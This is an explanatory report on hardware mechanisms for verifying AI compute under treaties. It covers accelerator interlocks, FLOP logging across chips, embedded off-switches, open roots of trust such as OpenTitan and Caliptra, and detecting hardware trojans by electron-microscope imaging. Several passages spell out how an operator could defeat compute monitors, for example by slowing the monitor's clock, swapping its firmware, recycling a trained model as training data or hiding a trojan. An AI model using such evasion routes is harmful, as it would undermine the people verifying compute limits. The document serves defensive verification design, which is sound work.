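If the operator later plugs in an undeclared accelerator D, it receives only encrypted data it cannot read. An agreement could use this to cap cluster size. The choice in step 3 is politically important because an outside authority would learn about every cluster before work starts and could block it. A table on the device avoids this, but someone, normally the manufacturer, has to compile it. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own list of keys so that anyone can compare the lists.

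AI workloads often send identical data to many chips, so A uses the same session key for all its recipients and encrypts the data only once. But an attacker who breaks into B can use A's key to read A's messages to C or forge new ones. A could occasionally sign a hash of everything it has sent, which would expose a forgery afterwards. Some network switches do arithmetic on data in transit, such as adding up results from several chips. They cannot do this with encrypted data, so they would need guarantee processors too.

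### The cost of encryption

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computation is needed for AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and reveals any changes to it. The encryption takes roughly 50 operations per byte and the check for changes about 25 more, or 75 in total. They compare this with the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Processing the 900 GB per second that NVLink carries would take 900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵), or 3.4%, of that peak.

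| Data to encrypt | Bandwidth | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe traffic | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| NVLink traffic | 900 GB/s | 3.4% |
| Memory traffic | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |

(Their published line for PCIe shows the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the 0.5% is right for 128 GB per second.)

These percentages are only order-of-magnitude estimates of the extra energy and board space, because the accelerator's matrix units are not built for encryption and a dedicated circuit would be more efficient. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical conditions, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong political support. By that standard, encrypting PCIe traffic would be easy to justify, encrypting NVLink would require a regulation, and encrypting all memory traffic would require strong political support. This is a good reason to keep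 the memory inside the enclosure.

Checking a random sample of the traffic without encrypting it would take less computation. If the receiver checks one block in 100, an attacker who changes a single block will escape detection 99% of the time, but one who changes 500 blocks has less than a 1% chance of escaping. The data would no longer be secret, though, and security would be much harder to reason about.

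### Counting FLOP across several chips

Verifying a cap on training compute means adding up the work of every accelerator that contributed to a model. If each chip keeps one running total and passes it on with its results, the total will include some work twice when data returns to a chip that has already worked on it. For example, if chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, B reports a total of 3,000. A then adds this to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 operations.

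Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each interlock keep a separate entry for every accelerator. Before training starts, the operator switches the accelerators off and on again to clear their memory, and each interlock sets its count to zero. Whenever an accelerator sends data, its interlock attaches its complete log. The receiving interlock compares this log with its own and keeps the higher number for each accelerator.

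The table follows three accelerators through a small training run, in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| Event | Log at A | Log at B | Log at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | A 40 | B 30 | C 30 |
| A sends data to B | A 40 | A 40, B 30 | C 30 |
| A does 10 more, B does 20 more | A 50 | A 40, B 50 | C 30 |
| B sends data to A and C | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 50 | A 40, B 50, C 30 |
| C does 10 more and sends data to A | A 50, B 50, C 40 | A 40, B 50 | A 40, B 50, C 40 |

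If the finished weights leave from A, the log adds up to 140, which is the total work the three accelerators did. With simple running totals, A would have added B's 90 and then C's 130 to its own 50 and reported 270. Keeping the higher number works because an accelerator's count never falls, so the higher number is more recent and already includes the lower. If the operator took the weights from B instead, the total would be 90, which is also correct because neither C's work nor A's last 10 units reached B.

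The verifier does not need to see any of these numbers. The guarantee processor at A can add up its log, compare the total with an agreed limit and sign a statement such as "the model with this hash took less than 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train". This keeps the exact total and the number of chips private. The parties should fix the limit in advance, because a verifier who could ask about one limit after another would soon narrow down the total. The owner should also keep the log's separate entries, which are needed to avoid counting shared work twice if two models are later combined.

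The log is small enough to be practical in most cases. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a cluster of a million accelerators would need roughly 30 MB. That is small compared with a transfer of several gigabytes but much larger than a short message, and intermediate devices might have to summarize the counts of whole groups.

Data from outside the cluster is a harder problem, because a developer could train a model up to the limit, save it, and bring it back as "training data" for a supposedly new run. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock hash all incoming data. An auditor would then confirm either that people produced the data or that the same hash existed some months ago. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ would need ten runs with nine delays between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten delays and get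 30.) Cheating would still be possible, but few developers could wait that long in such a fast-moving field.

The method also assumes that each interlock has a reliable count of its own accelerator's operations. The count could come from performance counters, the kernels or power readings, and an error in any of these would carry through to the final total. If none of them is trustworthy, the interlock could assume that the accelerator runs at peak speed whenever it is switched on, which for an H100 is about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per day. This would prevent an operator from under-reporting, but an accelerator that ran at 40% of its peak would appear to have done two and a half times its real work.

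### Checking what the computation was

Many rules depend on the kind of work as well as the amount. To find out whether a developer used reinforcement learning, for example, the verifier needs to know how the individual operations fit together. The simplest way to learn this is to save hashes of memory snapshots at random times and have the developer explain the snapshots to an auditor later. This takes a lot of skilled labor and may reveal trade secrets.

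An automatic classifier on the guarantee processor would keep the details of a developer's work private, but it would sometimes flag permitted work, and the developer might not want to reveal that work to prove it was allowed. A state that no longer cared about being caught could keep adjusting a forbidden job until the classifier passed it. A state cheating in secret would face a greater risk, because the verifier could later run an improved classifier on old logs.

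Petrie and Aarne consider a compute graph, a record of every operation and the data that went into it, the most promising approach. The developer's software declares each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample. As with inspections for altered chips, a few hundred checks would probably catch a developer who had falsified 1% of the declarations. The processor needs true readings of the accelerator's memory to make these checks, so the possibility of false readings over PCIe is a serious weakness for a monitor on the network card.

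The volume of records is also a problem. Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator runs 10 kernels per second and that each kernel takes 1 KB to describe, so a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce 1 GB of records every second. No single monitor could store them for long, so the guarantee processors would have to analyze the graph together, which Petrie and Aarne acknowledge needs significant research. A developer could also reasonably worry that the constant declarations would slow down training or make programs harder to debug.

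### Thousands of switches on the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a very different design, with thousands of small security blocks spread throughout the accelerator instead of a central monitor. Each block performs a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as sending data left or right according to its address, and does so only while it has permission.

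To get permission, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner forwards to an authorizer. The authorizer signs the number and returns it as a license. As in attestation, the random number prevents a license from being reused. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuits, then adds to its usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. When it runs out, the block stops and the chip's computations fail.

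The blocks take up very little room. Checking a signature requires about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, Petrie estimates that each block needs just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Attackers would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas they usually need only one weakness. A focused ion beam could alter one block, but doing so thousands of times on every chip would be extremely slow. The blocks also hold no secrets to steal, since the public key can't be used to make licenses. Petrie suggests mixing several designs on one chip, including some that use no cryptography, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not unlock all of them.

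The authorizer becomes the weak point. Anyone who stole its private key could issue unlimited licenses, and anyone who destroyed every copy could eventually shut down all the chips. Petrie recommends keeping distributed backups and requiring several parties to sign together. The authorizer would also need to produce about 230,000 signatures per second for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, if each block's license were renewed twice a day.

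Embedded blocks suit an owner or government that wants to make stolen or smuggled accelerators useless. They are the sort of component that Bill Foster's proposed licensing law would require. For verification they offer much less than flexHEG, because a block counts operations without identifying the model they serve. They are also hard to reconcile with a closed accelerator. Petrie says auditors should examine the chip's physical layout to make sure that no path bypasses the blocks, but the manufacturer wants to keep that layout secret. Publishing only the blocks' RTL would not show whether such a path exists.

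### Performance counters that already exist

The cheapest option is to use the counters already in the accelerator. According to Ansari, the H100 can track FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. A manufacturer could add logic that stops the chip when a counter reaches a licensed maximum.

Engineers built these counters to find faults and improve performance, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Monfared and colleagues warn that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress them. Ansari therefore considers counters the weakest of the three designs against an adversary and suggests them for domestic regulation with cooperative cloud companies. For higher assurance, Ansari prefers an enclosed guarantee processor, but notes that nobody has yet published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic passes through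 one.

### Prototypes so far

The August 2024 memo predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. At the time, a team was building a proof of concept from standard parts, with open hardware designs and software. Each unit was to cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. The proof of concept was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants from Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. The largest amounts were $1.3 million for two projects by the company Earendil and $1.2 million for the engineering company Amodo Design. Other grants were for the company TamperSec and several universities. By comparison, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working system for leading accelerators would cost between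 $10 million and $100 million.

In April 2025 they mentioned an existing flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator, but they gave no results. A year later Ansari still listed flexHEG among mechanisms without a working prototype. Both can be right, because an external power meter covers only one of the five data sources and does not control the data path.

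Monfared and colleagues, at Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts, tested a method that needs no monitoring chip. A remote verifier sends the GPU a fresh puzzle and times the answer. One puzzle requires large matrix multiplications, which keep the GPU's main AI circuits busy. A second requires many parallel guesses, and a third requires a long chain of steps that the GPU must do in order. A fourth test shows whether data is in the GPU's own memory or must come from somewhere slower. If a GPU that should be idle is secretly running another job, its answers should arrive late.

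The team ran such tests alongside realistic work, including language-model inference, and found that changes in timing and memory delays revealed meaningful patterns of use. A guarantee processor could use similar puzzles to cross-check its other readings. But Monfared and colleagues describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proofs. A late answer may mean that something else is using the GPU, but it doesn't identify what. The puzzles also consume power and computing time.

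## Building the monitor from open designs that already exist

A team building a guarantee processor could start from published security hardware designs. OpenTitan is a standalone root-of-trust chip, and Caliptra is a root-of-trust block that chipmakers build into larger processors. Both can store keys, check firmware and sign statements, which a guarantee processor also has to do. Neither can observe what an AI accelerator computes, so the team would still have to design much of the monitor itself.

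### OpenTitan, from 2018 to the first Chromebooks

Google began shipping devices with off-the-shelf roots of trust in 2009. The vendors gave it little or no access to the source code, and by 2014 Google had concluded that it needed its own design, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). OpenTitan started in 2018. Google's partners include the chipmaker Nuvoton, ETH Zurich, and the storage companies Seagate and Western Digital. The nonprofit lowRISC, founded at the University of Cambridge, hosts and maintains the project.

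According to OpenTitan's project history, the project was publicly announced in November 2019, and the RTL of its first chip, Earl Grey, was finalized in June 2023. Validated samples were available in February 2024, and Nuvoton began production a year later. Google expected Chromebooks with the chip to be on sale in 2025 but didn't announce them until March 2026, in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). Getting the chip into a product took two years and nine months after the RTL was finished.

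By then more than 275 people had contributed code, and the project was running over 40,000 tests every night. Google reports code coverage and functional coverage above 90%, for both the individual blocks and the whole chip. Code coverage is the share of the source code that the tests run, and functional coverage is the share of planned situations they reach, such as a loss of power during a firmware update.

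High test coverage is good evidence that engineers have found most ordinary mistakes, but weaker evidence against sabotage. Random tests would almost certainly never trigger a hidden function that responds only to one particular 128-bit number. But the tests are public, so an auditor can see which code they never reach and start reading there.

Google also plans to use the chip in its data centers. In March 2026 it said that engineers were preparing the deployment, which it expected to "land later this year". As of early December, it does not appear to have announced that the deployment is complete. A September 2024 Google document on its server security lists OpenTitan as a project used in its Titan security chips, but production of the OpenTitan chip had not yet begun. Chromebooks therefore remain the only confirmed large-scale use.

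### A laboratory attack on the chip

Reading the source code cannot show how a chip behaves under physical attack. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute for applied security, tested engineering samples and production chips. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes a very strong attacker who has the device on a bench and can open it.

The team first exposed the silicon by etching and milling away the package. Transistors give off a little light when they switch, and the team used this light to find the circuits that matter most for security. It then tried two kinds of attack. In side-channel analysis, an attacker measures a signal such as the chip's power use while it computes and tries to infer the secret key from it. In fault injection, an attacker disturbs the chip at a chosen moment with a laser or electromagnetic pulse, for example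 to make it skip a signature check. The targets included the main processor core, the memory and the circuits that speed up cryptography.

The published results give few details. Fraunhofer AISEC refers to "key security vulnerabilities" without listing them. Its joint announcement with lowRISC that it had joined the project as a testing partner mentions "several hardening measures" that will benefit future production runs and deployments. An outsider can't tell from this whether the team extracted a key, how long any attack took, or whether the chips already in Chromebooks have the fixes. Existing chips can't receive any fix that requires new circuits.

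The laboratory site holds a certificate at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, but that certificate covers only the site and is little evidence of how well the chip did in the tests. The tests also took place in cooperation with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, so a rival government might not regard them as independent. For a treaty, that government's ability to repeat the tests is more useful than the German team's verdict. The partners have published the test catalog for both kinds of attack, and a laboratory in Beijing could run the same measurements on chips it had bought itself.

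### Caliptra, a block inside larger chips

A separate chip on the circuit board checks firmware as it passes over a fairly slow connection, and an attacker with access to the board can tamper with that connection (Google, 2024). Caliptra avoids this weakness because it is on the same silicon as the processor it protects. When the processor starts, Caliptra stores hashes of the processor's firmware and settings and signs them with a key unique to that chip.

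AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft blog post. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware organization, hosts the project, and anyone may use the design for free or contribute to it. But the four founders make up the technical committee, which settles major issues by a three-quarters vote (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025). Chinese engineers could copy Caliptra and build it into their own accelerators, but they would have no vote on changes to the shared version.

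The alliance published the RTL for version 2.1 on October 15, 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). CHIPS Alliance (2026), a program for an industry conference that October, includes talks on version 2.2, which adds a USB connection and broader tests. The program does not show that 2.2 has been released, so 2.1 is the latest confirmed version.

Caliptra is small enough for a team of auditors to study. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) lists 1,640,145 logic gates, of which about 62% handle cryptography and keys. Caliptra also needs 585 KB of memory. At four transistors per gate and six per bit of memory, this comes to about 35 million transistors, or 0.04% of the 80 billion on an H100. Most of these transistors are in memory cells, which all look alike, so auditors have far less logic to understand than the total suggests.

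Independent firms have also applied formal verification to each release. This method proves mathematically that a property, such as "no software can read this key", holds for every possible input, but it covers only the properties that someone has specified.

It is harder to find out which products contain Caliptra. Google's 2024 document says it protects firmware in CPUs, GPUs and TPUs but doesn't name specific models. In a separate paper, Google says it extended the same security architecture to its TPUs, starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. Together, the two documents suggest that recent TPUs contain Caliptra, but neither states this. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) describes a built-in root of trust in the TPU after Trillium but doesn't identify its design.

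The evidence for other companies is even weaker. Axiado says it has integrated Caliptra into one of its server control chips. *Microsoft Azure Security*, a set of personal notes, reports commitments to use Caliptra in Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips, but also that the first chips were "only beginning to appear in 2026". Nvidia's role as a founder of Caliptra does not show that its GPUs contain it.

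### What is open and what stays closed

Both projects publish their digital logic. The parts that depend on a particular factory generally stay closed.

| Layer | OpenTitan, as made by Nuvoton | Caliptra, inside another chip |
|---|---|---|
| RTL | Open | Open |
| Firmware | Open reference version; products may use their own | Open, but the host chip's other firmware may be closed |
| Verification tests | Open, including physical attack tests | Open, with coverage reports |
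| Analog blocks | Not among the published files | Supplied by the host chip's maker |
| Memory macros (ready-made memory blocks) | Not among the published files | Supplied by the host chip's maker |
| PDK | Not among the published files | Depends on the foundry; closed for advanced chips |
| Layout | Not among the published files | Different for every host chip, and normally secret |

One of the closed analog blocks, the noise source, is critical for a monitor. It turns random electrical fluctuations into numbers that the chip uses to generate keys. A manufacturer that could secretly predict those numbers could work out the keys and forge the monitor's statements, even if the RTL contained no backdoors. Statistical tests would not reveal this, because numbers calculated from a secret seed can look random.

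The parties could protect themselves by each loading a secret random number when they install the device. The chip would hash both numbers with its own noise to produce its keys, and nobody could predict the keys without knowing all three inputs. This works only if the chip actually does the hashing and leaks nothing, so inspectors would still have to check that the silicon matches its published RTL.

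### Open tools and the processes they reach

Companies have put open RTL from OpenTitan and Caliptra into commercial products, but the factory layers of those chips remain closed. A monitor made with open tools and an open PDK would come closer to being fully open. Engineers can simulate a design with Verilator, convert its RTL into gates with Yosys, place and connect the gates with OpenROAD, and inspect the layout in KLayout. All four programs are free and open source. Two governments could each run the same steps and compare the resulting layout files, so neither would have to trust a commercial tool from the other's country.

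The tools are still improving. A July 2026 update from the CHIPS Alliance reported a first version of four-state logic in Verilator. Besides 0 and 1, a four-state simulator can represent an unknown value or a wire that nothing is driving. This helps engineers find circuits that work in simulation only because a register happened to start at zero. CHIPS Alliance's *Our Vision and Priorities for 2026* describes plans to bring several checking tools under one project, including one that generates random test programs for RISC-V processors.

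Manufacturing limits an open monitor more than design tools do. The open process design kits that allow commercial production go no smaller than 130 nm, and Basilisk, the open chip made at that size, runs at 62 MHz. That is fast enough for signing reports. If one signature took 10 million clock cycles, the chip could sign about six reports a second, and a verifier might want only one a day.

Basilisk's 62 MHz clock is far too slow for encrypting an accelerator's traffic. NVLink carries 900 GB per second, so a circuit at 62 MHz would have to process about 14,500 bytes per clock tick. Since AES works on 16-byte blocks, that would take roughly 900 encryption circuits working in parallel. A circuit built only for encryption could probably run several times faster than Basilisk, but the monitor would still need hundreds of them, as well as high-speed analog connections that the open kits lack.

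A practical monitor might therefore use two chips. An open chip made at 130 nm would hold the long-term keys, apply the rules and sign the results, and a commercial network card would do the fast encryption under the open chip's control. But the open chip would have to give the card its session keys, and a card with a hidden function could misuse them, so auditors would have to examine the card too, or sample its output to check that it encrypts everything as instructed.

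### From root of trust to guarantee processor

A root of trust is used mainly when a machine starts, while a guarantee processor has to keep monitoring for months. Adapting a root of trust for this job requires adding access to the accelerator's data, enough speed and memory to process it, a reliable clock, and rules for changing the firmware.

A monitor's position largely determines what data it can access. In Google's servers, the Titan chip sits between the memory that stores the startup code and the processors that load it. It can verify that the firmware is genuine, but it can't observe the matrix multiplications that follow. Caliptra is already inside the host chip, so a manufacturer could connect it to performance counters or memory controllers much more easily. But the manufacturer would have to agree, and foreign auditors would struggle to confirm those connections on a closed accelerator.

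One extension of Caliptra comes close to what an interlock needs. Engineers from Marvell and Altera are working on a protocol that would make Caliptra the source of encryption keys for other circuits on the chip, including those that protect memory and PCIe traffic. Petrie and Aarne's interlock similarly loads session keys into encryption engines to control which accelerators can work together. The conference program lists version 1.0 of the specification for release in October 2026. The protocol was designed to protect customers' data, so a treaty version would also need rules about who may join a cluster.

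Caliptra's 585 KB of memory would fill quickly. Petrie and Aarne's method of counting FLOP requires about 28 bytes for each accelerator that contributed to a model. Even with nothing else stored there, the memory would hold about 21,000 entries, and a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need nearly five times that capacity. Recording a compute graph at their assumed rate of 10 KB per second would fill it in about a minute. The monitor could keep its data in ordinary memory chips outside the root of trust, but it would have to encrypt the data and detect whether anyone had changed it or replaced it with an old copy.

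A monitor often needs a clock to measure elapsed time. This is easy to overlook because a root of trust can check a signature without knowing the date. Suppose a monitor has no trustworthy counters and counts an H100 as running at its peak speed of 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations per day whenever it is on. An operator who slows the monitor's clock by half could run the accelerator all day while the monitor records only 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

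The verifier can catch this by sending a fresh random number at the start and end of each day and having the monitor sign each number along with the clock reading. The clock also needs a battery to keep it running when the accelerator is off. Otherwise the operator could say the missing 12 hours were downtime. With a battery, the hours on and off should add up to the 24 that the verifier measured. If the total is 12, either the clock is faulty or someone has interfered with it.

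Firmware updates raise a different problem, because OpenTitan's designers wanted to give buyers control. OpenTitan's ownership transfer feature lets a buyer install firmware on its own schedule, without a second signature from the supplier. In a treaty, the buyer is the prover, who could replace the monitoring firmware with a less strict version. Attestation would reveal the replacement because its hash would differ, but by then the monitor might have missed weeks of work.

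Caliptra's approach is easier to adapt because it supports firmware signatures from both the chip's vendor and its owner. If the verifier held the vendor's key and the prover held the owner's, neither could change the firmware alone. But either could block an urgent repair by refusing to sign, so an agreement would need a deadline or a neutral party for emergencies. The firmware should also carry a security version number, as CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* describes, so that the chip can reject old versions with known flaws.

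### Keys and algorithms that can be replaced

Even a perfect update procedure fails if an attacker can forge the signatures it relies on. The first code a chip runs is usually in read-only memory, which cannot be changed after manufacture. If that code accepts only one signature method and someone breaks that method, an attacker can sign malicious firmware that the chip will accept as genuine. An update cannot reliably fix this, because the chip would check the update with the same broken method.

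Such a break can come with little warning. Cryptographers designed SIKE, a key-exchange method based on a scheme published in 2011, to resist quantum computers. In July 2022 NIST was still considering it as a possible standard. Weeks later, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) showed how to break it without a quantum computer. The attack recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. It does not work on the post-quantum standards that the US later adopted, but a chip with only SIKE in its circuits would have had no other method to switch to.

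OpenTitan is in a fairly good position for secure boot because it supports SLH-DSA, a post-quantum standard that relies only on the strength of a hash function. Older methods such as RSA depend on problems like factoring large numbers, which a new algorithm could suddenly make much easier to solve. Hash functions can fail too, but cryptographers have studied them for decades and know of no comparable shortcut, even for a quantum computer.

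In its announcement, Google claims post-quantum protection only for the first chip's secure boot. The planned second generation will also support ML-DSA, a lattice-based signature standard, for attestation. A monitor needs post-quantum attestation at least as much as post-quantum secure boot, because the verifier relies on the monitor's signed statements. If someone could forge a first-generation chip's attestations, its reports could be worthless even if its firmware were genuine.

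Keeping data secret requires another algorithm, for exchanging keys. In the interlock, one accelerator encrypts its session key with another's public key and sends it over. A spy could record the exchange today, break the public-key method in 2032 and read the model weights sent over the link. Replacing the algorithm in 2031 would protect only later traffic. Caliptra 2.1 already includes ML-KEM, a post-quantum standard for exchanging keys, and OpenTitan's second generation is due to add it.

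Fast, dedicated circuits for these algorithms take up space and are hard to change. Adams Bridge, the part of Caliptra that handles ML-DSA and ML-KEM, has 521,368 gates, almost a third of Caliptra's total. If a future discovery broke both algorithms, those gates would be useless. OpenTitan's accelerator for large-number arithmetic is programmable, so new firmware can add routines, though they probably wouldn't run as fast as on a dedicated circuit. They would also need testing against side-channel attacks. Slow cryptography is good enough for a monitor that signs a few reports a day, so its designers should prefer the programmable option where they can.

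The chip should also require two signatures on firmware, using methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. If one method fails, the parties can use the other to authorize new firmware, and the chip can permanently disable the broken check. The chip must support this from the first day, because nobody can safely add a second method once the only one has failed. Anyone who can change the algorithms can also install a weak one, so changing them should require the same joint control as any other update.

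The device's own keys must be replaceable too. Manufacturers typically treat Caliptra's chain of identity certificates as fixed once the chip leaves the factory. At the October 2026 conference, Microsoft engineers were due to present a way for the chip to generate new certificates from secrets that never leave it. A verifier could use this to give thousands of installed monitors new identities without visiting each one, provided it could still authenticate them during the change. If the old signature method had been broken, an impostor could request a new certificate in a real monitor's name, so the request would have to be signed with a method that was still secure.

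Old reports need protection as well. If someone breaks the signature method in 2030, a prover could forge a report dated 2027, or deny a real one by claiming the verifier forged it. The parties can prevent these disputes by exchanging hashes of all reports as they arrive and re-signing the reports with a newer method before the old one fails.

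## Checking that a finished chip matches its published design

Published RTL describes the chip its designers intended. Other companies carry out many more steps to produce the silicon, and a change made at any of those steps does not appear in the published files. A hidden malicious change is called a hardware trojan. In a guarantee processor, a trojan might leak the signing key, so that the operator could forge reports, or it might send the owner's model weights to a foreign intelligence service.

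In a December 2024 talk at the hacker conference 38C3, the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang distinguished between whether a chip can be hacked and whether someone has modified it. Fraunhofer AISEC's laboratory attacks on OpenTitan help answer the first question. To find modifications, auditors have to compare finished chips with the design files.

### Where a change can enter

| Stage | How a change could enter | Check most likely to find it |
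|---|---|---|
| RTL | A designer writes in a hidden function | Code review and formal verification |
| Design tools | Altered software adds logic while producing the layout | Rebuilding the layout, or comparing its gates with the RTL |
| Layout file | Someone replaces the file on its way to the foundry or on the foundry's servers | A signed hash of the file, or imaging of a few chips |
| Masks | A foundry employee alters the pattern | Imaging of a few chips |
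| Fabrication | The factory changes the process, such as the chemical treatment of some transistors | Specialized imaging |
| Packaging and delivery | Someone swaps in a different chip | Inspection of every chip |

An attacker could alter a chip's design without controlling the factory. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one employee with access to the files could make the change, as could an outsider who broke into the foundry's submission portal. The factory would then produce the altered design through its normal process without anyone else noticing.

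Even a trusted domestic factory would not remove the risk of tampering. According to NLnet's *Silicon verification*, wafers cross the globe several times after they leave the factory, as different companies package and test the chips and assemble them into products. A swap during delivery is much harder to find by sampling than a change to the masks or an earlier step, because it might affect only a few chips rather than the whole production run.

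### Reviewing the RTL

If a rival state wrote the RTL, auditors need to look for backdoors in the code before they check whether the factory followed it. They can start by reading the code and running the published tests.

Formal verification can rule out hidden functions that testing would miss. For a guarantee processor, auditors might specify that no sequence of inputs can make the private key affect an output, except through the signing circuit. A proof of this would rule out a trojan that releases the key after receiving a secret password. To rule out a trojan that under-reports FLOP, the auditors would also have to specify how the FLOP count should behave.

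Baker and colleagues describe formal verification as labor-intensive and difficult to apply to complex hardware, which is another reason to keep a guarantee processor small. They think progress in AI could make formal verification cheaper and more widely applicable, and that AI coding models could help auditors look for vulnerabilities. Auditors can use an AI-written proof without trusting the AI, because a separate program checks each step.

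Auditors also need to check how a published block connects to the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy. An accelerator might contain a perfect copy of Caliptra that has no control over the firmware it is supposed to check.

### Rebuilding the layout

Once auditors are satisfied with the RTL, they need to know that the layout came from it. The most direct method is to rerun the same tools on the same RTL and compare the new layout file's hash with the original's. Software developers call this a reproducible build. If the hashes match, the two files contain exactly the same shapes.

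A mismatch is harder to interpret. Layout software makes a huge number of choices about where to put gates and wires, and Baker and colleagues note that the results may vary between runs because the tools are built for efficiency. If one gate is placed slightly differently, the hashes will not match, even though the chip would work the same way. Rerunning the tools can also take a lot of computing power. Baker and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design, though a small monitor should need far fewer.

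Designers can make a match more likely by publishing the exact version of each tool, its settings and any random seed it used.

Alternatively, auditors can use circuit extraction, in which software reads the layout and works out which gates it contains and how they connect. Another program can then check that this circuit behaves the same way as the RTL, regardless of where the gates are. Auditors need to know what each cell in the foundry's library does, so an open PDK makes this easier. They also have to look for shapes that are not logic gates, because an attacker could build a trojan from analog parts.

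If two governments use the same copy of a layout tool and it secretly adds a backdoor, their layouts will match perfectly, so comparing them will not expose the backdoor. Extraction software from a different source could still reveal the extra gates.

Designers can also try to make a layout harder to alter later. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totaling 23 chip designers tried to harden layouts for a 7 nm process, while three experts looked for ways to insert trojans. Even the highly optimized layouts had some weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so auditors also have to inspect the silicon.

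### Photographing chips from four generations

The usual way to inspect a chip in detail is to open it and photograph the silicon with a scanning electron microscope, which can show features only nanometers across. This destroys the chip. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this method finds trojans in four chips made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes.

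A red team made ten changes per chip at random positions, and a blue team tried to find them without knowing what to look for or where. The red team could not alter finished chips, so it altered the design files instead, according to All About Circuits. In total, there were 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, or about 0.001%.

Some changes imitated an attacker adding circuits in unused space, which normally contains filler cells that do no logic. Others replaced one logic cell with another, such as a NAND gate with a NOR gate.

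The blue team removed silicon from the back of each chip with a computer-controlled mill and a chemical etch, then photographed the bottom layer, where the transistors are. Software stitched the images together and aligned them with the design file. It checked for added cells by searching for vias, small metal connections that appear as bright dots in logic cells but not in filler cells. It checked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference image of the expected type.

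| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
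| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three that it missed were replacements on the 28 nm chip. It also raised 517 false alarms across the four chips, 360 of them on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, so a cleaner laboratory would help. The missed changes are a bigger problem than the false alarms, because a person spending a minute on each false alarm from the 28 nm chip could check them all in six hours.

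Microscope time limits the method to small chips. At 36 hours for just under a square millimeter, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph an 800-square-millimeter die, roughly the size of a large AI accelerator. Features on a current accelerator are also much smaller than those on a 28 nm chip. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the work among several microscopes or using microscopes with many electron beams. They note that some machines that write chip masks already have 260,000 beams.

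The images also show only the bottom layer. To check the wiring above it, auditors would have to remove and photograph the other layers, and a modern chip can have up to 100. They could speed this up by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer.

### Cells that look the same

Puschner and colleagues thought machine learning could probably find the changes they had missed, according to innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Other groups have since trained models to identify cells and vias in chip images. But Dorschel and colleagues reexamined the 2023 images and found all the missed changes without machine learning.

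The method uses 50 images of each type of cell. Software aligns the images and maps where the vias should be, keeping only those that appear in most of the images to filter out dust and noise. It then flags any cell that fits another type's map better than its own type's. The method found every change on all four chips. It gave fewer false alarms on three of them, but more on the 65 nm chip, where bright spots in the images looked like vias.

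The red team chose its changes at random, but a skilled attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. Five pairs in the 28 nm library had vias in identical places and scored 1, as did one pair each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries. The closest pair in the 65 nm library scored 0.97. Most of the look-alike pairs have opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes on a signal unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it.

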